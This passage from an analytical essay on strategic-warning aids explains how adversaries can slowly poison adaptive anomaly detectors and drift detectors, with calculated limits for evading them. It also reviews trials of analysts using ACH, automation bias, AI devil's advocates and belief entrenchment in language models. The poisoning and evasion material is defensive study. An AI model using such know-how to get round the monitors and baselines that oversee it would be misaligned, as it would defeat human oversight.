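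But the adversary can make only a tiny change. To stay hidden for a time of order γ, it must make D shrink like 1/γ. For normally distributed readings, D is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, so the shift must shrink like 1/√γ. If γ is 10,000 days, the shift can be only about a hundredth of a standard deviation. That might be enough for someone slowly stockpiling fuel or digging tunnels, but nobody could mass an army that way.

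### A slow ramp against an adapting baseline

An adversary has a better option if the baseline moves. Most detectors need a moving baseline, because normal behaviour changes for innocent reasons. Suppose the baseline moves 1/30 of the way towards the latest reading each day. The table compares this baseline with a frozen one, using k = 0.5 and h = 4. It measures everything in standard deviations and ignores noise.

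| Change in the readings | Frozen baseline | Adapting baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump of 1 | Alarm on day 8 | Alarm on day 12 |
| Sudden jump of 0.9 | Alarm on day 10 | No alarm |
| Rise of 0.01 a day | Alarm on day 78 | No alarm after 300 days and a total rise of 3 |

With a frozen baseline, S grows by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each day after a jump of 1 and reaches 4 on day 8. With the ramp, S stays at zero until the readings have risen by 0.5, on day 50, and takes another 28 days to reach 4.

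The adapting baseline lags behind the ramp. The gap between them grows until it reaches 0.3, where the baseline's daily step, 1/30 of the gap, equals the ramp's daily rise of 0.01. Because 0.3 is less than the allowance of 0.5, S stays at zero however long the ramp continues.

By the same reasoning, an adversary can raise the readings each day by up to k times the adaptation rate without an alarm. Here that limit is 0.5/30 = 1/60 of a standard deviation a day, or about 6 standard deviations a year. Designers can calculate it before deployment. Slowing the adaptation tenfold cuts the limit to 0.6 standard deviations a year, but after an innocent jump of 1 standard deviation, such as the opening of a new barracks, the readings would stay above the allowance for about seven months instead of three weeks. A frozen baseline would not adapt to a gradual rise, but it would keep raising alarms about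 the barracks until someone reset it.

Noise makes the ramp somewhat easier to notice. With bell-curve noise, a standard approximation gives one alarm about every 340 days when nothing changes and one about every 60 days when the gap is 0.3. Over 300 days, the ramp would set off about five alarms, compared with about one by chance. An operator who investigated each alarm separately would find readings only slightly above the recent norm and would probably dismiss all five.

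The simplest protection is to keep both baselines and show both results. An analyst who saw "0.3 above the past month and 3 above last year" would know what happened, though not whether it was innocent.

An aid should not measure military capability against an adapting baseline. A baseline that adapts at 1/30 a day would have absorbed 95% of the Soviet move to the Czechoslovak border in the three months before the 1968 invasion, although the units could invade as easily in August as in May. Change detection suits signs of unusual activity, but for capability an aid should report how many troops are within reach of the border, whether or not the number has changed recently.

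Engineers now treat the ramp as a standard threat. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes it for automated greenhouses, where detectors retrain on recent weeks of data because plants grow and seasons change. An attacker who adds small, slowly drifting anomalies during retraining could train the detector to accept a damaging humidity spike, and the natural drift would help hide the attack. Storing old data does not automatically help. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that when a detector reuses a stored sample of past data at every update, corrupting that sample once affects all later updates. The frozen baseline therefore needs at least as much protection as the live data.

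### Cases unlike anything in the training data

CUSUM tracks quantities that someone chose to measure. An out-of-distribution score measures how far a whole case, described by many features, lies from a model's training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes two such scores.

A tool called CADE uses a neural network to place each case as a point in a space where similar cases lie close together. For each known class i, it measures the new case's distance dᵢ from the centre of the class and compares it with the median distance mᵢ among the training cases:

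scoreᵢ = |dᵢ − mᵢ| / (b × mᵢ)

where b is a constant. The out-of-distribution score is the lowest of these, so a case scores high only if it fits no class. Suppose a build-up lies 8 units from the centre of "exercise", where the median is 2, and 15 from the centre of "border dispute", where the median is 3. With b = 1 its scores are 3 and 4, so its out-of-distribution score is 3.

For each class, the other tool, Transcendent, calculates the share of training cases that differ from the rest of the class at least as much as the new case does. If only 2 of 200 past exercises were at least as unusual as the new one, the share is 0.01. Transcendent then multiplies the predicted class's share by 1 minus the highest share for any other class. A low product marks the case as doubtful.

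Yang and colleagues tested both tools in a setting that resembles an intelligence office. A classifier labelled software as harmful or harmless, a drift detector picked the 500 strangest samples, and a human examined those. To succeed, an attacker had to fool the classifier and stay out of the 500. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and built a substitute model to practise on.

Against the classifier alone, disguising the software with larger changes nearly always worked better. On one data set, the attack's success rate rose from 78% with small changes to 100% with large ones. When CADE was also in use, large changes could lower the success rate, because they made the software look unlike anything in the training data. Adding more poisoned training samples could also lower it.

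Transcendent, when it used the same kind of neural network, did not penalize large changes in the same way, because it measures distance from the boundary between harmful and harmless. A heavily disguised sample far on the harmless side can therefore score as a confident, ordinary case. This means one tool can rate a disguise as strange while the other rates it as typical. Yang and colleagues did not combine them, but a warning aid could compute both kinds of score and send a military build-up to an analyst if either flagged it. An adversary would then have to imitate an exercise closely as well as avoid looking like an attack.

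### Methods that tolerate some false data

Robust statistics starts by admitting that some of the data are bad. A common model is

P = (1 − ε) × P₀ + ε × Q

where P₀ describes honest data, ε is the share that may be corrupt, and Q can be anything, including whatever an adversary chooses. The designer then looks for a method that works tolerably for every possible Q.

Suppose five sources report 40, 42, 43, 45 and 0 armoured vehicles in a forest, and the adversary controls the last one. The mean is 34, but the median is 42. If the adversary controls three of the five and all three report 0, the median is 0. The median tolerates corruption only in a minority of independent sources.

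Robust methods of this kind discard whatever conflicts with the majority. That works well against a faulty sensor, but in a successful deception most of the reports may be staged and the outlier may be the only true one. An aid should therefore use the median for its estimate and still show the analyst the reports that conflict with it.

Capping each reading's influence does less harm to a lone true report. In the CUSUM example, one false reading of 10 adds 9.5 to S and sets off an alarm. If the rule treats every reading above 2 as 2, it takes three such readings in a row to set off the alarm. A matching cap at −2 stops a single false "all quiet" report from lowering S by more than 2.5. The caps also mean that a genuine, enormous mobilisation takes three days to raise the alarm instead of one, which is usually acceptable for strategic warning.

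Ordinary CUSUM also requires a description of how the readings will behave after a change, which warning analysts rarely have. Robust versions consider a set of possible descriptions and choose the rule that performs best under the least favourable one. *Quickest Detection with Rough Path Signatures* (2026) formulates the problem with uncertainty about behaviour both before and after the change.

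*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026) adds a choice between observations of different quality, with limits on the use of each. Its rule takes only a constant amount of time longer to detect a change than a CUSUM that always uses the best observations. An intelligence service faces a similar choice when it decides whether to rely on routine satellite passes or use a scarce collection asset. The result suggests that the service could save the asset until signs from routine passes have begun to accumulate, without losing much time.

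### Acting on the worst of several priors

Analysts often can't defend a single prior. Imprecise probability lets them use a set of priors instead, such as "between 1% and 10%". *Robust Bayesian methods* notes a long discussion of how such sets relate to prior-data conflict. One natural link is that a conflict gives analysts a reason to widen the set.

Leaders can then choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the priors in the set. In this invented example, an attack without preparation causes a loss of 100. Raising readiness itself causes a loss of 2 and removes 70% of the loss from an attack, while full mobilisation causes a loss of 10 and removes 90%.

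| Action | Expected loss at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Raise readiness | 2.3 | 5 | 17 |
| Mobilise | 10.1 | 11 | 15 |

If the set of probabilities runs from 1% to 10%, raising readiness is the best choice under the worst-case rule, because its worst-case loss is 5, compared with 10 and 11 for the other options. If the true chance is 1%, the loss from raising readiness is only 1.3 higher than the loss from doing nothing. If the set runs up to 50%, the best choice under the same rule is to mobilise.

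Every loss in the table grows with the chance of attack, so minimising the worst-case loss amounts to acting as if the highest prior in the range were correct. An adversary who can push that upper limit up can provoke repeated, costly mobilisations. Minimising the largest regret is harder to exploit. Regret is the difference between an action's loss and the loss of the best action for the same prior. Over the range from 1% to 50%, the largest regret is 35 for doing nothing, 9.1 for mobilising and 2 for raising readiness, so raising readiness is the best choice under this rule.

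### How far an attacker can drag a baseline

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) is the classic mathematical study of baseline poisoning. It examines a detector that averages the training data to find a centre and flags anything more than a set distance from it. Each accepted point then updates the centre. The attacker's best strategy is to keep adding points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the planned attack, which gradually moves the centre towards it.

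The centre's movement is measured in multiples of the detector's radius, r. If the detector starts with n points and keeps every point it receives, i attack points can move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n). If it keeps only n points, replacing old ones with new, the movement is i/n. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 attack points in the first case but only 3,000 in the second. Discarding old points lets the detector follow innocent change, but it also makes the attack far easier.

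Those formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, honest data keep pulling the centre back, and its expected movement can never exceed

ν / (1 − ν)

At 5% the limit is about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts.

This limit has a gap. As the centre moves, some honest points fall outside the accepted region, the detector rejects them, and the attacker's share of the accepted data grows. Kloft and Laskov therefore monitored false alarms on honest data. If the rate rose above a set level α, the system returned to a safe earlier state and stopped learning. With that safeguard, the limit on the movement becomes

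(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

which for ν = 5% and α = 0.5% is still only about 0.06.

They tested the theory on real web traffic, with 2,950 honest requests and 20 types of attack. By their calculations, an attacker would need to supply between about 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. For one attack the predicted minimum was 15.2%, and in simulation that attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

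A general staff is in a much stronger position than a web attacker, because it supplies nearly all the data about its own army. With 90% of the data, it can move the baseline by at most 9 radii, and with 100% there is no limit. There is also very little data. If a baseline rests on the last 20 mobilisations, an adversary can move it by a full radius with only 20 more, about as many as Egypt carried out in 1973.

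The false-alarm safeguard needs data that the adversary has not manipulated, which a warning aid does not have. As a substitute, analysts could keep records of quiet periods and regularly run them through the current detector. In the ramp example, an ordinary day from the start would lie 2.7 standard deviations below the baseline by day 300. If last year's normal days now look abnormal, the baseline has moved far, and someone should find out why.

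### Poisoning the detectors of a water plant

Later researchers tried poisoning on more complex detectors. Many used data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a scaled-down plant in Singapore. Its operators recorded seven days of normal operation and four days containing 36 attacks.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, attacked a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings and then reconstructs them. A large reconstruction error signals an anomaly. Their attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify a sensor's readings, but the detector retrained only on data that had not raised an alarm, so the attacker had to move in small steps, as in the ramp.

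The poisoning mostly failed. The researchers could hide only four of ten attacks, and they had to make those four smaller. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of them, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the fourth. The false water level had to remain consistent with the flow and the valve states, and the attacker could not change one slightly without disturbing the others.

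Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, later reported that the same two attack algorithms worked on synthetic and real data. They also cautioned that redundant sensors protect against faults but not against a targeted attack, because an attacker may reach all the related sensors together. The success of the extra sensors in the earlier tests therefore depended on the attacker not tampering with them.

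More recent results are worse for the defender. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared 11 detectors on the same plant's data. They added recorded attacks equal to 1% to 10% of the size of the "normal" training data. They mainly measured F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

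| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Attacks missed with clean data | Largest fall in F1 after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.87 | 20% | 0.67 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

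The sequence autoencoder had the best score on clean data, 0.881, but 1% poisoning cut it to 0.440. The scores of the simpler detectors in the lower half of the table hardly changed. Stability alone is not enough, though, since the isolation forest missed 42% of attacks even without poisoning.

The local outlier factor and the angle-based detector compare each new reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data. Once the training data contain a few attacks, a similar attack has close neighbours and looks normal. Principal component analysis summarises all the data together, so poisoning 1% of the data barely alters the summary. The weakness of the nearest-neighbour detectors would also affect an analyst, or a search tool, looking for a past build-up that resembles today's and turned out to be harmless.

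The two water-plant studies reach different conclusions mainly because their attackers entered at different places. In the 2020 study, poisoned data had to pass the detector before it could influence training, while in the 2026 study, recorded attacks went straight into the archive, as might happen through bad labelling or a compromised database. Screening new data therefore helps, but it does not remove attacks already stored in the archive as normal data.

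Warning archives probably contain such mistakes. If Egypt meant to attack in May 1973 and then postponed, recording that month as a harmless exercise mislabels preparation for an attack. One such month in a hundred recorded as quiet would be 1%, the smallest proportion that Ozbek and colleagues tested. Their figures do not apply directly to warning archives, because they come from one plant and because the researchers set each alarm threshold using clean data in which they knew which readings were attacks.

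### Staged drift

A drift detector monitors a stream of data to identify when a model has become outdated and needs retraining. An adversary can exploit it by faking a change, so that the model learns something false, or by obscuring a real change, so that the model adapts too late.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tested five existing drift detectors and a new one on 12 data streams. In one experiment they gave false labels to between 5% and 25% of the cases. As the share rose, models that relied on the existing detectors grew steadily less accurate, and many fell towards chance. The new detector limits the influence of extreme cases and can ignore inputs that look corrupt. The accuracy of models that relied on it never fell sharply.

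In a second experiment, Korycki and Krawczyk inserted between 10 and 100 blocks of 250 false cases, each block forming a coherent pattern. By their summary measure, all six detectors did worse against these blocks than against scattered false labels, although the scattered labels were far more numerous. Even 100 blocks contain only 25,000 cases, at most 2.5% of each stream of a million or more. The summary measure should be read with some caution, because its formula defines a loss, which should be low for a good detector, but Korycki and Krawczyk treat high values as good. Their accuracy curves for the false labels do not have this problem.

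A drift alarm is also poor evidence of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested whether drift alarms in a network-security system coincided with poisoned samples. When the attacker flipped labels, none did. When the attacker added noise to 40% of the data, one of an ordinary model's 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample, as did one of the two alarms from a model trained to resist attacks. A warning aid that raises no drift alarms could still have a poisoned baseline.

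### From networks and plants to wars

The water-plant benchmark used by Ozbek and colleagues has about 450,000 readings, 55,000 of them from attacks. Strategic warning has a handful of attacks per country, years apart and carried out in different ways. An aid that caught both attacks in a two-attack test might still catch as few as 22% in the long run, because at that rate it would catch both about 1 time in 20. Similarly, an aid that raised no false alarms in twenty years of monthly records might still raise one every seven years or so in the long run.

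There is also too little data on past wars to choose the threshold h by testing it on them. Designers can instead set h by how many false alarms leaders will tolerate, because there are enough quiet days to estimate the false alarm rate, but they will not know how many attacks it would miss.

The methods fit better one level down, on indicators such as rail traffic, military radio use, fuel deliveries and reservist call-ups. These produce readings every day, and CUSUM or an out-of-distribution score can establish that one of them has changed. The mathematics of the ramp also holds for these readings. To poison them physically, an adversary must also pay for physical activity, which a network attacker need not do. Twenty mobilisations cost fuel, wages and lost harvests, although decoys can make some of this cheaper.

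Physical consistency protected the water plant, and it can partly protect a warning aid too, because an army cannot move tanks without using fuel, railway wagons and crews. An aid that models these together, using readings from separately controlled sources, would be harder to mislead than one that tracks each alone. But an exercise also uses real fuel and wagons in the right proportions, so the readings would be genuine and consistent without showing whether the army planned to go home afterwards.

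## Experiments with analysts and officers

Researchers have tested whether detector alarms and tables of hypotheses change what intelligence analysts, army cadets and members of the public conclude. Most trials of structured methods have tested ACH, in which analysts score each item of evidence against several hypotheses. ACH has mostly failed to improve their judgement, while applying simple arithmetic to their answers afterwards has reduced their errors considerably.

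### Seeing contrary evidence and discounting it

In 1989 Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner asked pairs of army intelligence analysts which of three routes an enemy would take. In each of three rounds, the analysts received 15 reports, of which three supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine favoured neither. This balanced evidence should not have changed the odds between those two routes, but the analysts tended to become more confident in their first choice. They usually recognised when a report went against that choice, according to *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004). But they gave such reports less weight, often treated them as neutral, and sometimes took them for deliberate deception.

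Cheikes and colleagues then tested whether ACH would prevent this. They recruited 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had experience as intelligence analysts, and gave them 60 items of evidence about a 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The possible causes were careless loading, static electricity and sabotage by the gun captain. The early evidence favoured careless loading and sabotage, but by the end static electricity had the least evidence against it. Twelve people scored each item in an ACH table as they read it, and the other twelve scored the items only at the end. After every 15 items, everyone divided 100 points among the three causes.

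Participants who were more confident in a cause tended to score the next batch of evidence as more favourable to it, which suggests they were not judging the evidence only on its merits. The correlation was 0.28 in the ACH group and 0.36 in the other group, too small a difference to credit to ACH. Among people without analytic experience, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it, but experienced analysts showed no benefit. These subgroups had only five to seven members each, and the statistical test treated several correlations from the same people as independent, so the benefit to novices is less certain than it looks.

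Participants got the direction of the evidence backwards in only 14 of 984 ratings. Their bias was in how much weight they gave it. An item that supported a favoured cause might get +2, while a comparable item for another cause got +1 or 0. A warning aid that merely lists contrary evidence would therefore do little to correct the bias, because analysts can already see that the evidence is contrary. A more useful aid would have analysts record how much weight a possible observation deserves before they favour a hypothesis, then show them that figure when the observation arrives.

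### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The main trial with working analysts used an artificial problem with a calculable answer. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) randomly assigned half of 50 UK analysts to learn and use ACH, while the rest worked however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common each of 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe, and which of those traits the captive had.

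| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the traits alone | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, assuming that the traits are independent within each tribe. The third column uses the same rule with equal priors for the tribes. An analyst who weighed every trait correctly but forgot that the Acanda are rare would have ranked them first instead of last.

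Analysts who used ACH missed the correct probabilities by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others and 33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but any benefit from ACH is probably small, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points of added error to 2 points of reduced error. The ACH group was much better at judging which traits were useful, but its members who judged this well estimated the probabilities no more accurately than the rest of the group.

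The analysts' written work helps explain why. In it, *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) found that only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. ACH gives no instructions about such prior probabilities. Only 5 ACH users followed its central rule, to choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, while 19 also counted the supporting evidence. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. The right tribe was named by 9 of 25 ACH users and 8 of 24 others; guessing would have produced about 6 correct answers in each group.

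The trial therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after a half-day course. Following ACH's rules exactly might not have helped. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, ACH favors a hypothesis with almost no support and one item of evidence mildly against it over a hypothesis with four items strongly for it and one strongly against it.

Fifteen ACH users, but only one of the other analysts, checked whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed. This check could be the most valuable step in ACH against a deceiver, but it could not help analysts in this experiment because the instructions said that a truth serum had made the captive's answers accurate.

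Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH fails on such a tidy problem, nobody should expect it to succeed on a messy one. This is only partly convincing, because twelve traits on a page are easy to keep track of, whereas an agency might use an ACH table to keep track of hundreds of reports over months. The analysts also finished the task in a morning or an afternoon, so the trial could not test whether a completed table would change anyone's mind a month later.

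### Uncertain sources

Real reports come from sources that may be wrong. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a police background check and statements from two informants, graded on NATO's scales for source reliability and information credibility. The cases came in mirror-image pairs, so the answers within each pair should have mirrored each other. They were off by an average of 22 percentage points with analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and 18 without it, so ACH did worse, though the difference was borderline.

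Participants first said what probability each grade or phrase meant to them. Nearly a third assigned 0% or 100% to at least one. For 1 participant in 10, this made Bayes' rule fail because two pieces of evidence treated as certain contradicted each other. The experimenters replaced 100% with 99.99% to make the calculation possible. A warning aid needs a cap well below 99.99%, because "completely reliable" describes a source's past record, and an adversary may control the source now.

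ACH users also gave weight to worthless reports. When a participant thought an informant was no more likely to be right than a coin toss, the informant's claim still had about 30% as much influence as one from a perfectly reliable informant. At that rate, three or four worthless reports can cancel a good one, so an adversary who cannot corrupt an agency's best source could send the agency many reports through unknown sources. The experiment did not test whether people without ACH make the same mistake.

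In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, ACH users counted two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the duplication more obvious strengthened the tendency.

Karvetski and Mandel also cite a trial in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order of the evidence. The trial used the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to UK intelligence services, with a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. But it had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it may have missed a benefit.

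The layout of the table may matter too. In a later experiment, 161 staff and students at a UK university saw the evidence in an ACH table, in the same table with rows and columns swapped, or as plain text. Fewer relied on supporting evidence alone when each hypothesis had its own row, so they could read all the evidence about it in one line. This would be an easy change in a warning aid.

The same research included 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds already balanced supporting and contrary evidence, and nearly all of those changed their conclusion when the credibility of the evidence changed. Nine people relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends, and only three of them changed their conclusion when credibility changed. The group is very small, but ACH's central rule may distract people from asking whether the evidence is true.

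### Corrections after the judgement

Mandel and colleagues had more success correcting the analysts' answers than changing how they worked. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The correction finds the closest set of valid probabilities, so answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Correcting the answers cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Groups of two or three achieved most of the gain from averaging, and giving more weight to the more coherent analysts did not help.

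Part of this improvement came from moving the answers towards the middle. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of about 13 points, which is better than the typical corrected analyst. The error from averaging random answers approaches the same figure. So roughly two-thirds of the fall from 23 to 9 required no knowledge of the case, but the rest did. Larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, while larger groups of random answers did not.

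The correction needs changing before anyone uses it for warning. Suppose an analyst gives an exercise a probability of 80%, a bluff 40% and an attack 5%, which add up to 125%. The closest set that adds up to 100% is 70%, 30% and 0%, and once the probability of an attack is 0%, no later evidence could raise it. Dividing each figure by the total instead gives 64%, 32% and 4%, which keeps an attack possible.

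Averaging cancels errors that differ from one analyst to the next, but it cannot remove an assumption they all share. If every analyst in Aman had put war at 5% because of the concept, the average would have been 5%. Averaging can also hide well-founded dissent. If 19 analysts say 2% and one who has studied the enemy's plan says 60%, the average is again about 5%. A warning aid should show the spread of estimates and the reasons for the outliers alongside the average.

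Another correction moves forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, because earlier research by Mandel found that analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious. This could be dangerous when forecasting a rare attack, since squaring the odds, for example, would turn a 20% chance into 6%. An agency could fit such a correction to its many routine forecasts, but it would have too few attacks to know whether the correction also suited warnings.

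Training in probability has shown more promise than ACH. In a study reported by Karvetski and Mandel, only 53% of analysts consistently chose the hypothesis to which they had just given the higher probability. After brief training with diagrams that break a population into groups, 83% did. Dhami and colleagues also recommend asking people how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. Whenever an analyst dismisses a report, a warning aid could easily ask whether a report of equal quality that showed troops leaving would have seemed just as doubtful.

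### Does suspicion make people more accurate?

In the trial of the Cabinet Office's version of ACH, the possibility of deception or dishonesty influenced participants' judgements of credibility more than any other factor. But that version left credibility out of the final score and gave no guidance on how to assess it.

Suspicion improves accuracy only if it leads analysts to reject a larger share of false reports than of true ones. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are planted. An analyst who rejects 60% of all reports, regardless of kind, keeps 8 planted ones and 32 genuine ones, so a fifth of the remaining reports are still false and most of the genuine evidence is lost. An analyst who rejects 60% of the planted reports but only 20% of the genuine ones keeps 8 planted and 64 genuine reports, and the false share falls to a ninth.

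The limited evidence suggests that people often suspect reports that conflict with what they already believe. Tolcott's analysts sometimes called a report deceptive when it contradicted the route they favoured, and the victims in Whaley's historical cases believed forged plans more readily than genuine ones. But suspicion would have helped before the invasion of Iraq, when an informant's fabricated claims supported an important part of the case for war.

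None of the ACH trials separately measured how often people rejected true reports and how often they rejected false ones. An experiment could do so by planting false reports in half the cases. Some participants would grade each source before reading its report. If they told true reports from false ones better than the other participants did, agencies would have a reason to hide a report's content from whoever grades its source. A further version would need a human opponent who could choose and change the lies, which a fixed set of documents cannot reproduce.

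### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It occurs when people reject advice from a reliable machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an aircraft as an airliner, but the crew rejected the result.

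In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both errors with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly made the advice right or wrong.

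People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Describing the program as extensively tested raised the rate by only about 2 percentage points. These figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance in general.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public group, after adjustment for age, sex, AI background and practice scores.

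Military training may explain the gap, but the comparison cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The public also identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a program that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

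Kahn and colleagues found no difference in algorithm aversion between cadets and the public. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of all the easier AI rounds, and the public did so in 45%. The researchers conclude that reducing over-trust does not automatically reduce under-trust.

That conclusion is plausible, but these rates are weak evidence for it. They appear to include every round in which the advice was correct and the person did not switch, even if the person had already given the correct answer. Advice was correct in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258, and the study counts 229 rejections. If the cadets did as well as they had in practice, correct advice would have differed from their own answers in only about 60 rounds. Most of the "rejections" were probably agreement, so the real rate of under-trust in each group is unknown.

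A better argument for treating the two errors separately is that an officer who simply becomes warier of a machine will reject more of its right advice as well as more of its wrong advice. To reduce both errors, the officer has to get better at telling right advice from wrong. Cadets did respond to the description of the adviser, switching almost twice as often when it was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). That would usually be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the advice was equally likely to be right under either description.

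The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. These errors may matter most for strategic warning, since a poisoned baseline keeps the system from raising an alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An aid that correctly reported "no attack" month after month for years would accustom its users to trusting it when it raised no alarm.

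### AI critics for human groups

After 1973, Israel had an official unit for dissent for decades, but it did not prevent a surprise. One reason may be that people argue badly for positions they do not hold. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research in which assigned devil's advocates raised superficial or unpersuasive objections and the role strained their relations with colleagues. A language model does not have to work with the group afterwards. In one experiment it covers, an AI devil's advocate led groups to examine information more carefully in a risk-prediction task and improved their decisions under some conditions. According to the review, such research has concentrated on tasks whose answers researchers can check.

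Rank also hinders dissent, as it did for the junior Israeli analysts who warned about Hamas. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an experiment that recreated this problem in 12 groups, each with three seniors and one junior. The seniors later assessed the junior, and their assessment affected how the group shared out extra rewards. In one condition, an AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages. An intelligence agency could adapt this design by giving only the junior the decisive evidence and measuring how often the group accepted it.

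AI can also narrow an analysis. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites a randomised study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert analysts worked with AI agents with randomly assigned preferences about method. The experts followed those preferences in 86% of choices about what outcome to measure, what to compare it with, which population to study and how to weight the data. Several options may have been equally defensible in these data analysis questions, but similar choices can decide whether a warning appears at all. For example, an analyst who let an AI agent choose the baseline for a slow military build-up might see the small rise since last month and miss the large one since last year.

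If an AI critic objects on a fixed schedule, its objections will arrive whatever the truth is, like the fortnightly reports from the KGB's stations, so only the content of the objections can be evidence. The critic would be more informative if it could also report that it had found no good objection, and if the agency recorded how often the critic's objections later proved correct.

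## Experiments with language models

A language model that reads reports for an analyst can fail in two opposite ways. It can keep its first conclusion when good evidence counts against it, or it can accept evidence that an adversary wrote to mislead it. Most experiments test only one of these failures, and a useless model could pass either test. A model that ignored every report would never fall for a planted one, and a model that accepted every report would always revise its conclusions. (In these experiments, a model's "belief" is just the answer or probability that it gives.)

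### Belief changes that the starting belief predicts

A rational reasoner's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates it expects to hold tomorrow, so someone who expects to be more worried tomorrow should already be more worried today. With the hypothetical aid used earlier to explain Bayes' rule, an alarm raises the estimated chance of attack from 0.5% to 8.3%, but alarms come in only 5.4% of months. In the other 94.6%, silence lowers the estimate to 0.05%. Weighted by how often each happens, the two results average to the starting estimate of 0.5%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

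He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test. For many questions, they recorded a model's belief before and after it reasoned, and then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be close to 0 for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that high starting beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, whatever the question. The researchers call this belief entrenchment. A separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed there from 0 to 1. Its ratings agreed well with those of other models and two human raters.

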